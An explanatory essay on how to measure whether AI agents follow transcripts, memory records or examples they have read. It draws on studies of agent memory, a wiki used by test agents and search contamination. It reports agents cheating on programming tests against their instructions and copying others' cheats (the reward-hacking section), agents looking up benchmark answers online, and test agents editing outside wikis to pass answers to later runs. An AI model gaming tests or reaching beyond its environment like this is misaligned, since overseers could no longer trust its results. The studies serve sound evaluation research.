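A log can show that an agent read the path, but not that the agent followed it. The ideal comparison is with the run that the same agent would have produced without the path, and nobody can observe that run. Random assignment gets around this by comparing groups. Suppose a feature of the published path, such as a needless lookup, appears in a share a of the runs that saw the path and a share b of the runs that did not. If chance alone decided which runs saw it, the path caused the feature in at least a − b of the exposed runs. Among exposed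 runs with the feature, the share that owe it to the path is therefore at least

(a − b) / a.

With a = 0.90 and b = 0.30, this is two thirds. The true share can be higher, because the path may also have led some agents to omit the feature when they would otherwise have included it. For any single run, the formula gives only a probability.

### Showing, withholding and altering the path

The strongest design uses one model, one task and one harness, and randomly assigns each run to one of three conditions. The agent sees the published path, no path, or a copy of that path in which the experimenter has changed an arbitrary, harmless detail. The p-value from unexposed runs uses only the runs in which the agent saw no path.

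The altered copy is necessary because a path in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't follow it. For example, the path makes the prompt longer and reveals that the task has a solution. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this when they altered the stored experience of agents that learn from earlier runs. One system, ReasoningBank, stores only short summaries of lessons. Removing the summaries lowered its success in all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with unrelated advice, or even with strings of symbols such as "%$#&", made little difference. If the study had only compared runs with and without summaries, the advice would have appeared to cause an effect that seems to have come mostly from having some text in that place.

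Full transcripts had a stronger influence. In two other systems, success fell on most tasks when Zhao and colleagues emptied the stored runs or replaced them with runs of unrelated tasks. Agents may therefore be more likely to follow a published transcript than a short write-up. But an agent can change its steps and still succeed, so an unchanged success rate doesn't show that it ignored the text.

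Altering a detail of the path directly tests whether the path influenced the run. R begins with the email lookup, and a second version could harmlessly swap it with the name-and-zip lookup. Suppose the model does the email lookup first in 90% of runs without a path, in 97% after reading R, and in 40% after reading the swapped version. Agreement with R is then almost no evidence of influence, since 97% is barely more than 90%. But the rates after reading the two versions differ by 57 percentage points, which the model's own preference can't explain because it is the same in both groups.

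A good detail for these tests doesn't change the success rate, and the agent has a chance to reproduce it. Examples are an unusual limit of 17 search results or the name of a temporary file. It also helps if agents that haven't seen the detail rarely choose it or, when there are two options, choose each equally often.

Several details together can identify which copy an agent read. Ten details with two options each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, so an agent that chose evenly and independently would match any given version with probability 1/1,024. Partial copying is harder to detect. An agent that takes each detail from the copy it read with probability 0.4, and otherwise chooses evenly, will match seven of the ten on average. An unexposed agent matches at least seven in 17% of runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Over 20 runs, the copying agent would match 140 of 200 details on average, while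 an unexposed agent would match 100, with a standard deviation of only about 7.

An agent could also borrow the main plan but discard the odd details. The altered copy would not reveal this borrowing, and only the condition without a path could.

### Runs guided by a known path

Researchers have tried parts of this design, mostly to improve agents. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the model, task, retrieved run and tool budget fixed and varied what the agent received: nothing, the full run, a general summary, or a short note adapted to the new task. They made 2,391 tasks by taking stored runs and changing values such as the user, file or date. If an agent used an old value, that would indicate copying from the material it received, because nothing in the new task would suggest that value. The experiment measured success, which averaged 62.3% with the adapted note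 and 51.6% with the full run. Copied values may explain some of the extra failures with the full run, but agents could also have lost track of the task in a long transcript.

*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of similarity. The model Qwen-3.8-27B turned a successful run into a runbook that listed milestones, checks and pitfalls, but not the finished solution. The same model then solved the task again in a fresh environment with the runbook in view. For two tasks, the study compared pairs of runs that had used the same runbook with pairs that had used different ones. The tasks were to work out how a program parses Markdown, a text format, and to reproduce output from the fluid-simulation software OpenFOAM.

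| Similarity, from 0 to 100 | Markdown, same runbook | Markdown, different | OpenFOAM, same runbook | OpenFOAM, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact commands, ignoring order | 19.1 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| exact commands, in order | 24.6 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| programs used | 66.9 | 52.9 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| edit similarity of action classes | 53.6 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 63.1 |

On the OpenFOAM task, a shared runbook slightly increased the similarity of exact commands but not of broad action classes, so comparing only action classes would not have revealed the shared runbook. The highest scores in the table are also the least informative, because even runs with different OpenFOAM runbooks scored 84.4 for similarity in the programs they used.

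The evidence is thin because the 28 pairs in the OpenFOAM comparison come from only eight runs, four for each runbook. There are 35 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, so a test that reshuffled the runs could not give a p-value below 1/35, or about 0.03. Every run had a runbook, and runbooks for the same task probably shared much of their advice, so the table may understate the effect of reading one.

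Li and colleagues compared the guided runs with each other, not with the original run. On the Markdown task, following the guidance made the runs much shorter. The original agent took 64 turns, many of them spent looking for a compatible parser. The runbook named the parser, and the median successful guided run took 32 turns. If the number of commands per turn stayed the same, the edit similarity between the original and a 32-turn guided run could be at most 0.50, however closely the guided agent followed the runbook.

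No study appears to have measured how similar an agent's run is to a transcript the agent had retrieved from the web, so nobody knows how high the similarity score usually is when an agent follows a transcript it finds.

### Memory records and similar tasks

Agents with a memory allow a related test, because the harness selects which records they see. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studies three such agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. Before each task, the harness retrieves one to four records of similar tasks and puts them in the prompt.

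The study compared how similar the new task was to the retrieved task with how similar the two outputs were. For the hospital agent, a code-plagiarism detector scored the similarity between the new code and the code in the closest record. For the network agent, the score came from embeddings. For all three agents, output similarity rose with task similarity, which Xiong and colleagues call the experience-following property.

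The plots may overstate this relationship. They show running averages over a long series of tasks, and two averages that both rise as the memory fills will appear related even if individual tasks show little connection. For the driving agent, the appendix also defines output similarity as the closeness of the planned path to the correct path rather than the retrieved one. If that definition is right, the driving plot shows that the agent became more accurate, but not necessarily that it copied more.

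A more basic objection is that similar tasks have similar correct answers. Two questions about hospital records that differ only in the patient's number need almost the same code, so the new code would resemble the old code even if the agent had never seen the old code. Comparisons across tasks therefore can't distinguish copying from this expected resemblance.

A comparison on fixed tasks partly answers the objection. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the tasks and the records retrieved for each one the same, but replaced the agent's own plans in those records with correct ones. The agent performed worse with its own plans from the start. The tasks and their similarity to the records were the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the contents of the records.

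The errors also spread, because the agent's flawed plans entered its memory and served as examples for later tasks. The gap between the two versions grew when the memory accepted every plan or used a lenient filter. With a strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own plans than with the correct ones.

These results show that the records influenced the agent, but not that it reproduced particular errors, since a bad example could lead to a different kind of bad plan. Another of the study's experiments could have tested this. The researchers added random noise of known size to the stored plans, and the success rate dropped within 500 tasks. If they shifted a stored plan by ε and the agent gave that plan a weight of w, its new plan should have shifted by wε on average. The researchers could have estimated w by comparing the new plans with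 the noise, where w is 0 if the agent ignores the record and 1 if it copies it completely. The study reports only the success rate for this experiment.

### Copying on the agent wiki

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from June 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on series of timed questions about public statistics. The agents discovered they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their test environments, and they posted questions and answers there for other runs of the same test. Each agent ran for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so any information that reached later agents went through the wiki pages.

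De Marzo and colleagues analysed the 1,201 usernames that had edited at least one page about a test question. For each of 17 wording conventions with two competing forms, they recorded which form a username used first and how common that form already was on the page. A slope of 1 between the two would mean that agents used a form at the same rate as it already appeared on the page.

Their model of the choice between forms A and B is

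P(A | ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ,

where ρ is A's share of the uses on the page. The two floors, μ_A and μ_B, represent habits that the page doesn't change. If the page shows only B, ρ is 0 and the agent still writes A with probability μ_A. If the page shows only A, ρ is 1 and the agent writes A with probability 1 − μ_B. Form A is therefore

(1 − μ_B) / μ_A

times as likely on a page that shows only A as on a page that shows only B. The last column of the table gives this ratio on the assumption that the two floors are equal.

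| Kind of convention | Example | Slope | Average sum of floors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 0.94 | 0.09 | 21 |
| near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 | 0.23 | 8 |
| typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 | 0.28 | 6 |

For coined names, each floor is 0.045 and the ratio is 0.955/0.045, or about 21. A coined name is better evidence of influence than a typographic habit because agents seldom produce one they haven't seen. But the equal split hides any difference between forms A and B. If the floors were 0.08 for A and 0.01 for B, the ratio would be 12 for A and 92 for B.

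The ratio for typographic habits may be too low for an agent's first edit. Floors of 0.28 imply a slope of 0.72, but the measured slope was 0.86, which would correspond to a ratio of about 13. The slopes come from first uses only, while the floors also include later uses, when agents often kept to a form they had already written regardless of what the page showed.

The page also predicted wording better than recent edits elsewhere. In 348 first uses, the majority form on the page differed from the majority form among the last 30 uses, and the agent followed the page in 72% of these cases.

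Usernames are an example of an arbitrary detail, since nothing in the test suggested one. Agents built them from parts such as "Scout" and "Helper", choosing each part roughly in proportion to how common it was among recent names. The previous 30 names (coefficient 0.83) predicted a newcomer's choice much better than the 30 before those (0.19). A fixed habit of the model could explain why "Helper" was popular, but not why its popularity depended on the latest names.

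These results concern wording and names, not the order of actions. An agent could copy "R4" from a page and still solve its question in its own way. De Marzo and colleagues had no log of what agents read, so they reconstructed what each agent could have seen and showed that it predicted what the agent wrote. Nobody assigned agents to pages at random. Agents that wrote on the same page were usually working on the same question, which may itself have favoured "deadline" over "horizon". This objection is weaker for "R4" and "#4", because the subject of a question gives no reason to prefer either.

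### Answers found by searching

Researchers can block a source to create the condition in which a web-searching agent cannot get the answers from it. Han and colleagues at Scale AI examined three question-answering benchmarks and found that on about 3% of questions, agents retrieved the dataset with the correct answers from Hugging Face. The agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

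The drop is good evidence that access mattered, because the questions were the same before and after. The drop may understate the effect of finding an answer, since further tests suggested that other sites also leaked the datasets. The effect on the overall benchmark score is small, since a drop of 15 percentage points on 3% of questions would lower it by less than half a point.

Logged addresses are a rough record of what an agent read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, point out that a page on Hugging Face may contain a question without its answer, while forums and exam sites may contain both. They therefore also checked the retrieved text in their study of six medical benchmarks. They measured the longest passage that the page shared with the question, as a fraction of the question's length, and asked a language model whether the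 page revealed the answer. On one hand-labelled benchmark, the model identified 83.3% of the leaked answers with no false positives.

Logged exposure is weaker evidence than assigned exposure because the groups of questions being compared may differ in difficulty. On the benchmark MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch answered 97.5% of questions correctly when it found the answer and 84.4% when its searches returned only addresses associated with benchmarks. When it found the question's text without the answer, it answered only 61.7% correctly. Seeing the text is unlikely to have made the agent so much worse, so the questions in that group were probably harder, and the other groups may also have differed in difficulty.

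Wang and colleagues also compared an agent's tentative answers before and after a leak in the same run, which keeps the question fixed. In their example, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework site, and immediately abandoned its own reasoning. For an investigator, a sudden change just after the agent opens a page is more informative than the similarity of the whole run. The change could be a coincidence or come from legitimate information on the page, so this comparison works best alongside runs in which the page is blocked.

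### Copied cheats

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to the three-condition design. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected. Agents could open a file containing their teammates' code, and in many of the experiments Vaid chose its contents.

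In one experiment, the file contained zero to three cheats that the system had labelled as accepted. The last column below is (a − b) / a.

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in view | Cheated with one in view | Minimum share of cheating due to the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |

The file clearly influenced all three models, but a single cheat is much better evidence of influence for gpt-4.1 than for gpt-5.6-luna, which often cheated without an example. In all 84 runs where Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of following the example. A log of what each agent had read would have recorded the same exposure for Claude as for the agents that cheated.

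Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed what the file said about it. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 96% cheated when the file said the cheat had been accepted, and 68% when an added line said an audit had later reversed the decision. Unlike an arbitrary detail, the label can change what an agent thinks is allowed, so this comparison helps explain why agents copied but does not trace particular pieces of code. Approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat when told of the reversal, perhaps because it showed them a method that worked.

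Here an agent counts as copying if it adopts the cheat, even if it writes its own code. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for matching text could have missed all of them. Vaid used a program to flag likely cheats, and language models that didn't know the experimental condition then checked them. To trace the code as well, an experimenter could plant cheats that do the same thing but are coded in arbitrarily different ways. One might check for the test's input directly, while another looks up the answer in a table. If later agents tended to use whichever version they had seen, they would have copied the implementation as well as the idea.

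Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 runs, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Experiments that use artificial examples could therefore underestimate how often agents follow real ones.

Exposure can also affect later tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file both times. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first problem, the rate was 39%. A log for a single task could therefore omit a path that the agent had read earlier in the conversation.

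### Reconstructing who built on whom

In laboratory tests like these, the researcher can record which agent saw which code. Open platforms rarely have such a record, so researchers sometimes use similarity to infer what an agent saw. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on EinsteinArena, a website where agents work on open mathematical problems and can read each other's best solutions. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. Agents on the site raised the best known number from 593 to 594, and further work based on their method raised it to 604.

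To draw a family tree of the solutions to this problem, Bianchi and colleagues described each submission by 140 numerical features, such as the distribution of angles between points. They rescaled the features, calculated the distance d between each pair of submissions, and converted it to a similarity

s = exp(−d / C),

where C is the median distance over all pairs. The parent of a submission is the most similar earlier one, provided that s is at least 0.42 for the same agent or 0.48 for a different agent. The researchers chose the higher cut-off by hand. If no earlier submission qualifies, the new one starts its own branch.

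The cut-offs are lenient. A pair at the median distance has a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.37, and a similarity of 0.48 corresponds to 73% of the median distance. A submission can therefore be assigned a parent from another agent's work when the two are only somewhat closer than a typical pair. The more submissions there are, the more likely at least one will qualify by chance. The similarity scores also depend on the rest of the collection, since adding many unrelated solutions would increase C and make every existing pair look more similar.

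If two agents both improved the same public solution, the method could show the later agent's version as descended from the earlier one, because it can't tell a parent from a sibling. Good solutions to the same problem may also be alike because the mathematics requires it, just as successful runs share steps the task requires. The tree therefore shows which solutions resemble each other and which came first, but not who read whose work.

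KawaiiCorgi, the agent that completed the solution with 594 spheres, started from another agent's construction, which was available on the site, and used its own new optimisation method to remove the remaining overlaps. This account of how the agent worked is stronger evidence of borrowing than the similarity score alone.

Of the fingerprint's 140 features, 27 depend on the order in which a submission lists its points, which has no effect on whether the solution is valid. An agent that downloads a solution and adjusts it will often leave the points in the same order. Two agents that found the same arrangement independently would almost never list the 594 points in the same order, unless both had sorted them or generated them by the same procedure. Bianchi and colleagues treat these features as secondary because they contain little information about the geometry, but they may be the most informative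 part of the fingerprint for tracing copies.
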